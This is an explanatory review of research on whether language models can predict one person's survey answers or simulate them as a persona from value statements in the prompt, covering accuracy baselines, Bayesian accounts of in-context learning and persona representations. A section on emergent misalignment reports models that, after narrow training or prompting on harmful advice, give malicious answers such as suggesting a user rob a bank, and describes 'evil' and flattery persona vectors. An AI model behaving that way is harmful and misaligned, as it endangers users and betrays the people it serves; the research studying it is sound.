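# Can a language model hold one person's values from examples in its prompt? Evidence from value prediction, persona simulation and synthetic surveys

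## What it would mean for a model to hold a person's values

Researchers increasingly use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to estimate what particular people believe. In one test, a model reads fifty sentences that record one person's answers to a survey. The person might somewhat trust people they meet for the first time, disagree that work is a duty towards society, disagree that adult children owe their parents long-term care, and think it especially important that children learn responsibility at home. The model then receives short lists of statements about immigration, religion and other topics, and must choose the statement in each list that this person would most likely accept. In one list, the options are that the person attends religious services often, not often, or practically never, apart from weddings and funerals. The person also answered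 that question in the survey, so the researchers can check the model's choice.

Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) designed this test in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, using 50 to 200 sentences per person. The sentences are value statements, which express what a person believes, prefers or holds important. They serve as in-context examples in the prompt, guiding the model's answers without changing its weights, the numerical settings fixed by training. Held-out questions are those whose answers are hidden from the model.

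The prompt in this test calls the respondent "Person A" and asks the model to predict A's choices from outside, as a research assistant would. Other studies ask the model to answer as the person, who is then its persona, the character it speaks for. A persona may be invented or a real individual, as in the digital twins that researchers build from long interviews and questionnaires. In either case, saying that a model "holds" someone's values is primarily a claim about its answers, and the strength of that claim depends on what researchers check.

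### Two ways of measuring values

Person A's answers come from the World Values Survey, a research project that has interviewed representative national samples since 1981 and has covered almost 120 societies. Its standard questionnaire covers topics including democracy, gender equality, religion, work, family, migration and trust. The seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, has 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories, according to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*. Each respondent answers a couple of hundred questions on very different subjects, so a researcher can show a model some of that person's answers and still have many left to test it on.

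The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values more narrowly. In his theory, they are broad goals that people everywhere recognise because they derive from shared needs: those of the body, of dealing with other people, and of group survival. The original version arranges ten values, including security, tradition, benevolence, power and self-direction, in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as self-direction and stimulation, are compatible because one action can serve both. Opposite values conflict, so someone who pursues novelty and independence will often have to give up some conformity. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) treats the circle as a continuum that researchers can divide as finely as they need, and a refined version of the theory divides it into 19 values.

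His portrait questionnaires measure these goals indirectly. Each item describes somebody in a sentence or two, for example "It is important to her to have a good time" for hedonism, and respondents rate how much that person resembles them, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The versions have 21, 40 and 57 items. The shortest takes most people two to five minutes and is part of the European Social Survey, but it measures each value less reliably. Schwartz reports reliability coefficients, which approach 1 when items for the same value agree with one another, averaging .57 over the ten values for the 21-item form and .77 for the 57-item form, so a profile from the short form is already somewhat imprecise before it is given to a model.

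Raw ratings also combine what a person cares about with how high they tend to rate everything. Someone who rates benevolence 6, self-direction 5 and tradition 4 has the same priorities as someone who rates them 4, 3 and 2. Researchers usually subtract each person's average rating, which leaves +1, 0 and −1 in both cases. Schwartz recommends using relative priorities for most purposes, because behaviour and attitudes tend to depend on trade-offs between values.

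### Four senses of a stable profile

In the simplest sense, a model that has read Person A's fifty statements has A's profile if it can predict A's other answers. Jiang and colleagues measure this by counting matches between predicted and actual answers on 39 held-out questions, three from each of 13 topics. The measure is easy to understand, but people agree on many questions, so a model can get many of A's answers right just by knowing what most people answer.

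To tell A apart from other people, a model must also give different answers for A and B where they differ, and the difference must be in the same direction. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) illustrates this by considering what happens when a model's predictions for one question are randomly reassigned among the respondents. The average and the spread stay the same, but each prediction is no longer linked to the person it was made for. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) points out that even the estimated effect of an experimental treatment could survive such a reassignment. A study that checks only averages and distributions therefore cannot detect whether the predictions contain any information about individuals. Of 52 empirical papers that Ahn and colleagues reviewed, 35 compared only average answers and 11 compared distributions.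 Only six compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions, and none of those six reported how accurate it would be to predict the average answer for everyone.

In a third sense, a model holds A's values if it expresses the same values for A in different contexts, such as after a chat about cooking and after a chat about chess. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) tests this by adapting two measures that psychologists normally use to compare the same people at two points in time. Rank-order stability is how well several personas keep their order on one value, for example whether Jack still puts tradition higher than Jane does when the conversation changes. Ipsative stability is how well one persona keeps the order of its own values, for example whether Jack still puts tradition above achievement. The study computes each measure as a correlation between the orderings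 in two contexts, then averages over every pair among five contexts.

Neither measure compares the model's answers with those of a real Jack, so a model could portray him with perfect consistency and still be wrong about him every time. One measure can also be high when the other is not. If every persona expressed the same ordering of values in every conversation, ipsative stability would be perfect even though the personas did not differ from one another.

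Researchers can disagree about which changes of context should be irrelevant. Schwartz's questionnaires deliberately name no situation because he regards basic values as holding across situations, yet he accepts that a person's priorities at work or in the family may vary around the general ones. If a model's answers shift after an unrelated chat, that looks like a fault in the simulation, but the real person may also answer differently about colleagues than about children.

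Last, a model might preserve the pattern among a person's values. Suppose A rates tradition 5 and self-direction 4 on the six-point scale, and the model predicts 4 and 5. Each prediction is off by only one point, but together they reverse the order of A's priorities.

Even without a target individual, researchers can test whether simulated people combine values the way humans do. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave six models the 57-item questionnaire 300 times under each of several prompts and mapped how the 19 values correlated. With the bare questionnaire, the maps looked little like the human circle. When the prompt also told the model to answer as someone who cares about one particular thing, such as protecting nature, the maps fit human data much better. For Gemini Pro at its least random setting, the misfit fell from 0.87 to 0.11. The models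 rated the named value and its neighbours on the circle higher, and the opposite values lower.

That is evidence of coherence but tells us little about fidelity, because the 300 personas did not represent real people. A real respondent may combine values in an unusual way, such as rating both power and benevolence high. A model that pulls every persona towards the typical circle would represent that respondent less accurately, even though the character would be more believable.

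### Five people and three models

A small example shows how far the scores can differ. Five people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 5, and three imaginary models predict their answers.

| | Answers for persons 1 to 5 | Exact matches | Scaled accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2, 3, 3, 4, 3 | | | |
| Model A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0.90 | none |
| Model B | 3, 4, 4, 5, 4 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
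| Model C | 3, 2, 4, 3, 3 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |

Scaled accuracy gives partial credit for near misses. It is one minus the average error divided by the range of the scale, which here is 5 − 1 = 4. Model A is off by one point for two of the five people, so its average error is 0.4 and its score is 1 − 0.4/4 = 0.90. Model B is off by one point for everyone and scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

Correlation measures whether people who answer higher than the others also receive higher predictions. The five people's answers average 3 and differ from that average by −1, 0, 0, +1 and 0. Model B's predictions average 4 and differ from their own average by the same amounts, so its correlation is 1. Model A has the best accuracy, but it predicts the same answer for all five people and so can't tell them apart. Its correlation is undefined, and *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) records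 such cases as zero.

Model C is a small example of the shuffle. Its predictions are the five human answers assigned to the wrong people, so they have the right average and spread but contain no information about who answered what. It still has higher scaled accuracy than Model B. For many purposes B would be more useful, because a researcher with a few human answers could notice that its predictions are one point too high, subtract the point, and get all five answers right. No correction of that kind helps A or C.

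Real data show the same split between correlation and accuracy. On one question about feeling a lack of control, Peng and colleagues compared simulations given only demographic facts with simulations given each person's long survey record. The correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555, while scaled accuracy barely changed, from 0.892 to 0.907.

The correlations above compare different people on the same question. Some studies instead correlate one person's predicted and actual answers across questions. A model can score well on that measure by rating honesty above wealth, for instance, as nearly everyone does, even if it gives the same answers for every person.

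### What to compare a score with

An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. Uniform random guessing would give an expected scaled accuracy of 0.68 on the five people above, not far below Model B's. Peng and colleagues found that random answers averaged 0.629 across their survey outcomes.

The majority baseline predicts that everyone will give the most common answer. Model A is such a baseline. For numerical answers, researchers often use the average instead. This baseline can be hard to beat. In *PrivacySIM* (2026), a test of whether models can predict individual users' privacy decisions, the majority answer was right 48.8% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, given information about each user, was right 40.4% of the time. The comparison slightly favors the baseline, because the users' own answers helped determine the majority.

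A demographics baseline predicts a person's answers from facts such as age, sex, country and party, without any statement of their values. The simplest version is a lookup table that finds real respondents with the same characteristics and returns their most common answer. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared four language models with such a table on the same respondents. Given only demographic facts, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table on questions from the World Values Survey. The result shows that a language model may predict less accurately from demographics than a simple count of survey answers does, but it doesn't show what value statements would add.

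One objection to both baselines is that they need other people's answers to the same question, which don't exist if nobody has asked it yet. Ahn and colleagues mention a study that left majority baselines out for this reason. The objection matters if the aim is to replace a survey, but much less if the claim is that a model has captured an individual. The majority baseline uses nothing about the individual, so a score it can match is no evidence that the model knows anything about that person. Nor does a score below the baseline show that the model lacks such knowledge. Model B scores well below Model A and still puts all five people in the right order. Running the same model without the personal information is a useful further check, because it isolates what the value statements contributed.

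The upper reference point is people's own consistency, since a model can't reasonably be expected to match a person's answers better than the person does. Respondents sometimes change their answers when asked a question again, because of second thoughts, inattention or mood. Retest consistency measures how well they reproduce their earlier answers. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions, it averaged 81.72% over 17 tasks.

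Normalised accuracy divides the model's accuracy for a person by that person's retest consistency. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), participants answered a large American social survey twice, two weeks apart. Their two sets of answers matched 81.25% of the time, and the simulations were 68.85% accurate, which gives a normalised accuracy of 0.85. Random guessing would have been right 27.03% of the time on those questions, so even guessing would score 0.33.

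Normalised accuracy can exceed 1 because a person's earlier answer is itself noisy. If someone is equally likely to answer 2, 3 or 4 on a five-point scale, a constant prediction of 3 is off by two thirds of a point on average, while their previous answer is off by eight ninths. The constant prediction would have a normalised accuracy of about 1.07, even though it uses no information about the person.

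Ahn and colleagues recomputed accuracy for the *Twin-2K-500* participants and found that language models given each person's survey record reached 89.0% of retest accuracy. Predicting the same answer for everyone, the average of the other participants' answers, reached 92.6%.

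## How a model could infer a person from a few examples

Accuracy scores don't explain how a language model gets from Person A's fifty statements to an answer about immigration or religion, but the way it was trained might. During training, a model repeatedly receives part of a document and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The documents come from many authors who disagree with one another, so a model that always predicted the average author's next word would often be wrong. A model can predict better by using the text so far to narrow down who is writing. On this account, the fifty statements work like the opening of a document, from which the model infers what sort of person would hold those views and then predicts what that person would say about something else.

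### Predicting text by inferring its author

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrates the idea with a toy encyclopedia. Some of its imaginary authors believe one set of facts, some believe a different set, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten facts that one author believes, without identifying the author. Andreas trained a small network to predict the text of 10,000 such articles. Partway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for one type, it produced that type's beliefs 89% of the time. The articles it wrote freely were split almost evenly among the three types, so the network had no consistent beliefs of its own.

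Large models can also infer an author's aims from a prompt. In an experiment Andreas describes, a model answered questions that people on the internet usually get wrong. About 38% of its answers were truthful with an ordinary prompt. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Neither of these prompts included facts about the test questions, so the model must have used the kind of speaker the prompt suggested. Andreas accepts that such results cover only small parts of what an author believes or wants, and a tendency to tell the truth is much simpler than a person's values.

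Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave the idea a mathematical form. They assume that every training document has a hidden "concept" that makes some continuations likelier than others. A model that reads a prompt doesn't know the concept, so it weighs up the possibilities:

p(answer | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

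The second factor is the probability of each concept given the examples. As examples accumulate, concepts that fit them poorly become less probable, and the prediction depends increasingly on the one that fits. Xie and colleagues proved that the predictions become as good as possible with enough examples, if the right concept differs enough from the others. This holds even though a prompt of separate examples looks unlike ordinary text.

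They also trained small networks on artificial documents from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length, because a longer example carries more evidence. Networks trained on only one concept did not become more accurate with more examples. They meant the theory for tasks such as matching famous people to their nationalities. Extending it to Person A means treating a type of person as the concept.

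### What five agreements reveal

Suppose there are only two types of people, equally common. Dutiful people agree with 70% of statements about family obligation, and independent people agree with 40%. An agreement is 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 times as likely to come from a dutiful person as from an independent one, so it multiplies the odds of "dutiful" by 1.75. A disagreement multiplies them by 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

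| Answers seen | Odds of "dutiful" | Probability of "dutiful" | Chance of agreeing with the next statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% | 55% |
| 1 agreement | 1.75 to 1 | 64% | 59% |
| 5 agreements | 16 to 1 | 94% | 68% |
| 35 agreements, 15 disagreements | about 9,800 to 1 | over 99.9% | 70% |

After five agreements, the odds are 1.75⁵, or about 16 to 1, so the model is 94% sure of the person's type. But if it predicts that the person will agree with the next statement, it will be right only about 68% of the time. Fifty answers would remove nearly all doubt about the type but raise that accuracy by just two percentage points, because people of the same type still answer differently.

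Some of the remaining 30% comes from people's own inconsistency, which no model could predict. The rest comes from differences among dutiful people. Suppose half of them always agree with a statement, perhaps because of their religion, and the other half agree 40% of the time. A model that could tell the halves apart would predict agreement for the first half and be right every time, and predict disagreement for the second and be right 60% of the time, for an average of 80%. To tell them apart, it would need a finer set of types and examples that bear on the difference between the halves. More statements about family obligation wouldn't help if both halves answer them the same way.

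Real models do update roughly like this in at least one setting. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of how a persona answers yes-or-no questions. The personas included a narcissist and someone who believes life has no meaning. Each question asked whether the model would make a given statement. The persona's answer was "yes" half the time and "no" the other half, so the model couldn't succeed by repeating one word. Its answers changed slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off, as they would if each example multiplied the odds. Predictions from a Bayesian formula had a 0.98 correlation with the model's probabilities in conditions the researchers had left out when fitting it. Those conditions were different strengths of a direct adjustment to the model's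 internal state, so the result doesn't show the formula would work for new people.

The formula also needed a correction, because each additional example counted for less than the one before. If five agreements counted as only √5, or about 2.2, the odds in the table would be 3.5 to 1 instead of 16 to 1. The square root is only an illustration. Bigelow and colleagues estimated from the data how quickly the weight of additional examples fell.

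There is evidence of a deeper departure from Bayesian reasoning. A Bayesian reasoner's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions it might make after seeing the next answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. In the example, the prediction after five agreements is 68.3%. A sixth agreement would raise it to 69.0% and a disagreement would lower it to 66.7%, and the weighted average of the two is 68.3%. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply expert knowledge for statistical predictions, cites research in which language models violated this condition. Bayesian inference may therefore describe a model's behaviour approximately without being the procedure the model carries out.

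### One character or many possible ones

A model that has identified the right type still hasn't settled on one individual. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, explain this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. The chatbot makes each answer consistent with the earlier ones, without first choosing an object as a person would. If the user gives up, asks for the object and regenerates the reply several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time. Shanahan and colleagues suggest thinking of a model's character as a similar range of possible characters that narrows as the conversation goes on.

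Person A's statements would rule out many characters and leave many others. If researchers ask about immigration in one prompt and religion in another, the two sampled answers may each fit the statements but come from different characters, and the combination might describe nobody. Always taking the most probable answer would remove the randomness, but it would also make the simulated A more like the typical person who fits the statements. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a model represents its characters explicitly.

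They were mainly describing models before the additional training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, extend the account to that training. They argue that a model first learns from its training documents to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. Each training example makes the Assistant more like a character who would have given that response. If developers train a model to slip security flaws into code, the responses fit a malicious character better than a competent and honest one, and the model starts behaving badly elsewhere too. If the user in those examples explicitly asks for flawed code, the same code fits an obedient assistant, and the wider bad behaviour does not appear.

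The Assistant's own preferences might therefore bias a model's predictions of other people's values, pushing Person A's predicted answers towards the Assistant's views. In one test by Marks and colleagues, the model had to continue a message from a user who had promised to toss a coin. The result would decide whether the Assistant calculated a probability with dice or helped to poison a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the result that led to the dice problem in 88% of its continuations and the other result in 1%. Before its assistant training, the same model typically gave each result a probability of about 50% across fifty versions of the test. But few survey questions involve anything as repugnant as poisoning a city, so the effect on predicted survey answers could be much smaller. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour their account explains.

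### Matching without a profile

A rival explanation is that the model answers each question separately, without forming a profile of A. If asked how often A attends religious services, it could find the statement about religion among the fifty and answer accordingly. If no statement is relevant, it could use a stereotype that fits a few of the statements, such as the elderly churchgoer, or give the most common answer.

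There is good support for this. All fifty statements stay in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to summarise them. Language models also contain induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what followed it. Some researchers think these partly explain in-context learning. Surveys often ask several questions about the same subject, so copying from the nearest statement would often give the right answer. A model that defaults to common answers would do about as well as a majority baseline, which is close to what several studies in the previous section found.

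The two accounts are hard to tell apart because a matching process could use all fifty statements and weight each one by how well it predicts the answer across the population. Its predictions could then be the same as those of a model that infers a type first, and it would make little practical difference which of them "really" has a profile. The accounts make clearly different predictions only if matching is cruder, relying on a few similar statements or a single stereotype. Researchers can then look for differences by reordering the examples, changing the topic, or testing people with unusual combinations of values.

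Order doesn't matter in the worked example, because 1.75 × 1.75 × 0.5 gives the same result in any order. A process that gives more weight to recent or neighbouring statements would change its answers when someone shuffles the list. Xie and colleagues tried all 24 orders of sets of four examples in their artificial task, and accuracy varied by 10% to 40%. Earlier work had found GPT-3 similarly sensitive to order on real tasks. This sensitivity is evidence against ideal Bayesian inference, but it is weaker evidence for matching, since a network that infers concepts imperfectly could also be sensitive to order. Shuffling Person A's fifty statements and counting how many predictions change would test for the same effect.

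Testing a model on topics its examples don't cover distinguishes the accounts better. If the model infers a type of person, statements about parents and children should change its predictions about immigration, to the extent that views on the two go together in the population. A model that only matches the question to similar statements would have none to use. Researchers can test this by removing every statement on the question's topic and checking whether the rest still improve the prediction. An improvement would rule out only the narrowest kind of matching, though, because a model could also use a stereotype to link the topics.

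Inferring what type of person someone is can predict their answers less well than simple matching when they hold an unusual combination of views. Suppose a model recognises only conservatives, who agree with 80% of religious statements and 20% of pro-immigration statements, and liberals, for whom the figures are reversed. Someone agrees with five statements of each kind. Each agreement with a religious statement multiplies the odds of "conservative" by 4, and each agreement with a pro-immigration statement divides them by 4, so after ten answers the odds are back at 1 to 1. The model would then predict a 50% chance of agreement with the next statement of either kind, even though the person agreed with all ten. Simple matching would predict agreement and probably be right.

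The result changes if the model also includes religious supporters of immigration, who agree with 80% of both kinds of statement, even if it assigns this type a prior probability of only 1%. Ten agreements are 4⁵ = 1,024 times as likely from such a person as from a conservative or a liberal, so the probability of the rare type rises from 1% to about 91%. Rarity is therefore no great obstacle if the model can represent the combination. It is less clear whether a model can represent combinations that were missing from its training. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, in-context learning failed on concepts absent from the network's training. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, reports more encouraging work in which networks behaved like Bayesian predictors and handled classes of mathematical function that were absent from their training.

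### Directions for character inside a model

A model could represent a new combination by building it from separate traits. In a 2025 project with Anthropic, Runjin Chen and colleagues looked for such traits and described persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the method. Researchers collect responses that show a trait and responses that don't, average the activations for each group, and subtract the second average from the first. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations as it writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

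As Marks and colleagues recount, the 2025 project found vectors for "evil", flattery and a tendency to make things up. Examples in the prompt could move a model along these vectors, as could instructions or additional training. This supports the inference account because it suggests that examples act through a general representation of character. According to the textbook, later researchers made ten vectors for the Big Five personality traits, one for each end of each trait, and found that they could add and subtract them to control several traits together. A model that can combine traits might represent a person unlike anyone in its training. But being agreeable and conscientious doesn't determine most of a person's views on immigration or the family.

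In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped characters more broadly in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as gamer, consultant and oracle, and averaged its activations for each role it played recognisably. Between 4 and 19 dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation among roles. The main dimension ran from fantastical characters such as ghosts and bards to assistant-like ones such as reviewers and consultants. The roles' positions along it were nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The version of Gemma without assistant training had almost identical dimensions, so the model had probably learned them from ordinary text.

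If models generalise from a few clues about a character, we would expect them to represent characters along a small number of general dimensions. But so few dimensions may not capture individuals. All 275 roles are archetypes, and the map doesn't show whether a model distinguishes between two consultants who disagree about immigration.

Another of the study's results fits the matching account better. In long simulated conversations, the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how assistant-like the next response was, but only about 10% of the variation in how much this had changed since the previous response. Lu and colleagues conclude that how assistant-like a model is depends mostly on the most recent message and much less on how assistant-like it was before. A model that worked out its character afresh for each question would behave this way. But the latest message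 itself depends on the earlier conversation, and being assistant-like is not the same as having particular values.

### Narrow examples that change a whole character

The clearest evidence that models carry a character from one topic to another comes from research on harmful behaviour. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in a single field, such as car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Afterwards the model also gave malicious or illegal advice on unrelated matters, such as suggesting that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment.

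To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's activity into many features, each of which may correspond to a recognisable idea. They compared GPT-4o before and after the training and narrowed 2.1 million features down to the ten that most influenced the harmful behaviour. The most influential one responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced harmful answers, and weakening it in the retrained models suppressed them. In a model trained to write insecure code, further training on about 120 examples of secure code cut the rate of harmful answers to 0.1%. Such a quick reversal suggests that the earlier training had brought out a character the model could already simulate.

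Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar results in four open models. After training on harmful medical, legal or security-related answers, the models gave misaligned answers to 17% to 35% of general questions, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good answers. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B raised the rate to 62%, though only a fifth of the features they selected had such an effect. Strengthening randomly chosen features did almost nothing in the three models where they tried this, so the effect did not come simply from disturbing the model. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated the influential features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

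Prompts alone can have a similar effect, which is closer to the case of Person A. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, then asked it 64 other questions. When the advice appeared as documents to consult, less than 1% of the answers were harmful. When it appeared as demonstrations, a series of questions and answers for the model to continue, the share was 30 to 32 percentage points higher. The difference remained on 35 questions unrelated to the examples, about subjects such as wishes and philosophy. On these questions, the financial demonstrations led to harmful answers 28.6% of the time and the financial documents 1.1%.

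Copying from the most similar example can't easily explain why advice about money changes an answer about philosophy. The inference account explains it better, because reckless advice is evidence of a reckless or malicious speaker. But the rival account also allows for stereotypes, and the villain is a very familiar one. Shifting a model from good values to bad ones is much easier than getting it to match one person's particular mixture of values. The effect was also smaller in Grok 4.1 than in Gemini, and several other models didn't show it.

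Liu and colleagues' comparison also suggests that the wording of a value experiment matters. When they added an instruction to continue the style of the harmful documents, the rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 68%. A prompt that asks for a prediction about Person A makes the value statements more like documents, while a prompt to answer as A asks the model to continue A's behaviour. The same fifty statements might therefore affect a model differently in prediction and persona studies, so a good prediction score does not guarantee a convincing persona.

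### Well-known characters and private people

Under either account, famous people and fictional characters are much easier for a model to infer. Marks and colleagues point out that a language model has to model Barack Obama in some way to continue his speeches, and its training documents contain plenty of material for doing so. Putting his name in a prompt lets the model draw on all of that material at once. Vetter and colleagues cite research in which a well-known character's name was enough to produce coherent behaviour that fitted the character's personality, including hostile behaviour from villains. They also cite work which found that safety training makes models portray openly malevolent characters less faithfully.

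The model has no large body of writing about Person A to draw on and can infer nothing from the name, so it must rely on the fifty statements and what it has learned about people in general. If A is typical of some group, a few statements may be enough for the model to infer A's other views correctly from that general knowledge. But if A is a religious supporter of immigration in a country with few such people, the same knowledge will lead the model to attribute views to A that A doesn't hold.

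Success with famous characters is therefore weak evidence that a model can simulate private people, because the model may be relying on what others have written about the characters rather than inferring anything from the examples. Researchers also cannot check a simulated Obama against the real Obama's private answers to a long survey. To test whether a model can infer a person from examples, researchers need people who do not appear in its training data and whose answers to other questions they already have.

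## Predicting a person's other answers from their value statements

Jiang and colleagues built a dataset called IndieValueCatalog from the World Values Survey. They took 93,279 respondents and 253 questions from the survey and rewrote the answer options as value statements. The survey's records are public, so some may have been in a language model's training data, but they are rows of number codes without names.

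The statements come in two forms. The "refined" form has a separate statement for each answer option, so someone who strongly agrees that work is a duty towards society gets a different statement from someone who just agrees. The "polar" form merges the options on the same side, so both people get the same statement. A model that correctly predicts which side A is on, but not how firmly, can therefore do well on the polar form and badly on the refined one.

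Jiang and colleagues set aside 800 people for testing and used three different sets of 39 held-out questions. Each set gives 31,200 predictions, so a difference of two or three points between methods is unlikely to be due to chance, but a difference of a few tenths of a point could be.

### Behind the most common answer

With no information about the person, GPT-4o was right 54.8% of the time in the coarse form. Demographic facts alone raised this to 60.3%, 50 value statements to 60.6%, and 200 statements to 63.5%. Fifty statements about subjects such as trust, work and family therefore improved accuracy about as much as a short list of facts like age, sex and country. Later statements helped much less. The first 50 added an average of 0.12 percentage points each, and the next 150 added 0.02.

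The best model without special training was right 64.7% of the time, almost the same as the majority baseline's 65.0%. These scores look like a partial success in the paper's headline comparison, which is with random guessing.

| Method | Coarse form | Fine form |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, 200 value statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 65.0% | 48.7% |
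| Answers of similar respondents | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training on the survey | 74.7% | 60.6% |

GPT-4o did learn something from the 200 statements, because they raised its accuracy by 8.7 points. Before seeing any statements, its best strategy was to give the most common answer, but it guessed that answer so poorly that it scored 10.2 points below the baseline. Like Model B in the earlier example of five people and three models, GPT-4o may have useful information about individuals and a mistaken idea of the average.

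But some of that 8.7-point improvement may not come from information specific to A. If a model predicts a secular American's answers by default, almost any respondent's statements would lead it to predict that religion matters more to people. Researchers could measure this general correction by showing the model 200 statements from a randomly chosen stranger instead of A's and seeing how much of the improvement remains.

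Later work on other surveys also found that models estimate average answers poorly. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) gave eleven open-weight models eight of each respondent's earlier answers and asked for the probability of every option on a new question. They then averaged the predictions over all respondents. Depending on the model, between 22% and 51% of the predicted answers would have had to move to other options to match the real distribution. The figure was about 2% for a simple regression fitted to other people's answers.

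A correct prediction in the fine form must have both the right side and the right strength. If GPT-4o found the right side about as often in both forms, it chose the right strength in only 56% of those cases (35.6/63.5). The same calculation gives 81% for both the trained model and the method that uses similar respondents. Where a side has two options, random guessing would choose the right strength 50% of the time.

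Oddly, GPT-4o did worse with 200 statements than with demographics alone. The statements may have led it to predict more pronounced views than A has, which would make its predictions slightly worse in the coarse form and much worse in the fine one. The scores alone can't confirm this.

### What similar respondents show

A method without a language model can predict many of A's held-out answers from the other 200, so the problem isn't that a person's values are barely related to one another. The method finds other respondents who gave answers like A's to the questions it can see, and predicts that A will answer a held-out question as they did. It was right 73.7% of the time in the coarse form and 59.5% in the fine form, 8.7 and 10.8 points above the majority baseline.

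The matching method has an advantage because it can look up how thousands of people answered the held-out question, which GPT-4o can't do. The comparison still shows that A's statements contain a good deal of information about A's other answers, and that GPT-4o failed to extract most of it.

The information may still be less personal than it seems. The majority baseline uses the most common answer worldwide. Respondents who resemble A will often come from the same country or share A's religion, so part of the improvement over that baseline probably comes from identifying A's society. A comparison with the most common answer in A's own country would show how much of the improvement is specific to A.

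### What training on the survey taught the model

Jiang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to predict respondents' answers from their statements. On people who were not in the training data, the trained models, called IndieValueReasoners, reached 74.7% accuracy in the coarse form and 60.6% in the fine form. They were 11 points more accurate than GPT-4o in the coarse form and 25 points more accurate in the fine form.

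The size of the improvement is less certain, because the paper reports two scores for Llama-3.1-8B before training and doesn't explain the difference. The score is 58.2% in a figure that compares untrained models and 54.3% in the table of trained models. Training added either 16.5 or 20.4 points in the coarse form, depending on which score is used.

Learning the most common answer to each question would be enough to bring the model to 65.0%, which could account for between two fifths and half of the improvement, depending on which starting score is right. The remaining 9.7 points must come from using the statements. But the matching method gains almost as much over the baseline just by comparing patterns of answers, so the model needn't have learned much beyond which answers tend to go together.

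For the survey's own questions, knowing which answers go together may be all there is to learn. If a model infers what type of person is speaking, that knowledge is how it gets from one value to another, just as a friend might guess A's politics from A's religion. To show that it has learned about people more generally, the model would have to predict their answers to questions that were absent from its training. IndieValueCatalog can't test this, because the test people were new to the model but the training had covered all 253 questions.

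*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the missing test. The researchers used more than 40 data sources, many of which contain a series of judgements by the same person. They set some sources aside for testing and trained three models on the rest to adapt to whoever produced the examples in the prompt. They then tested the models on 1,000 sequences of answers from respondents to the World Values Survey, none of which was used in training, with up to 21 earlier answers in the prompt.

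| Model | Before any further training | After assistant training | After Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% | 40.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.1% | 40.6% | 44.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% | 39.4% | 41.7% |

Training to adapt to other people's data raised accuracy on the survey by 0.1 to 3.2 points, compared with at least 16.5 points from training on the survey itself. The comparison is rough because the two studies differ in the number of examples and the format of the questions, but it suggests that most of what Llama learned from IndieValueCatalog was specific to that survey's questions.

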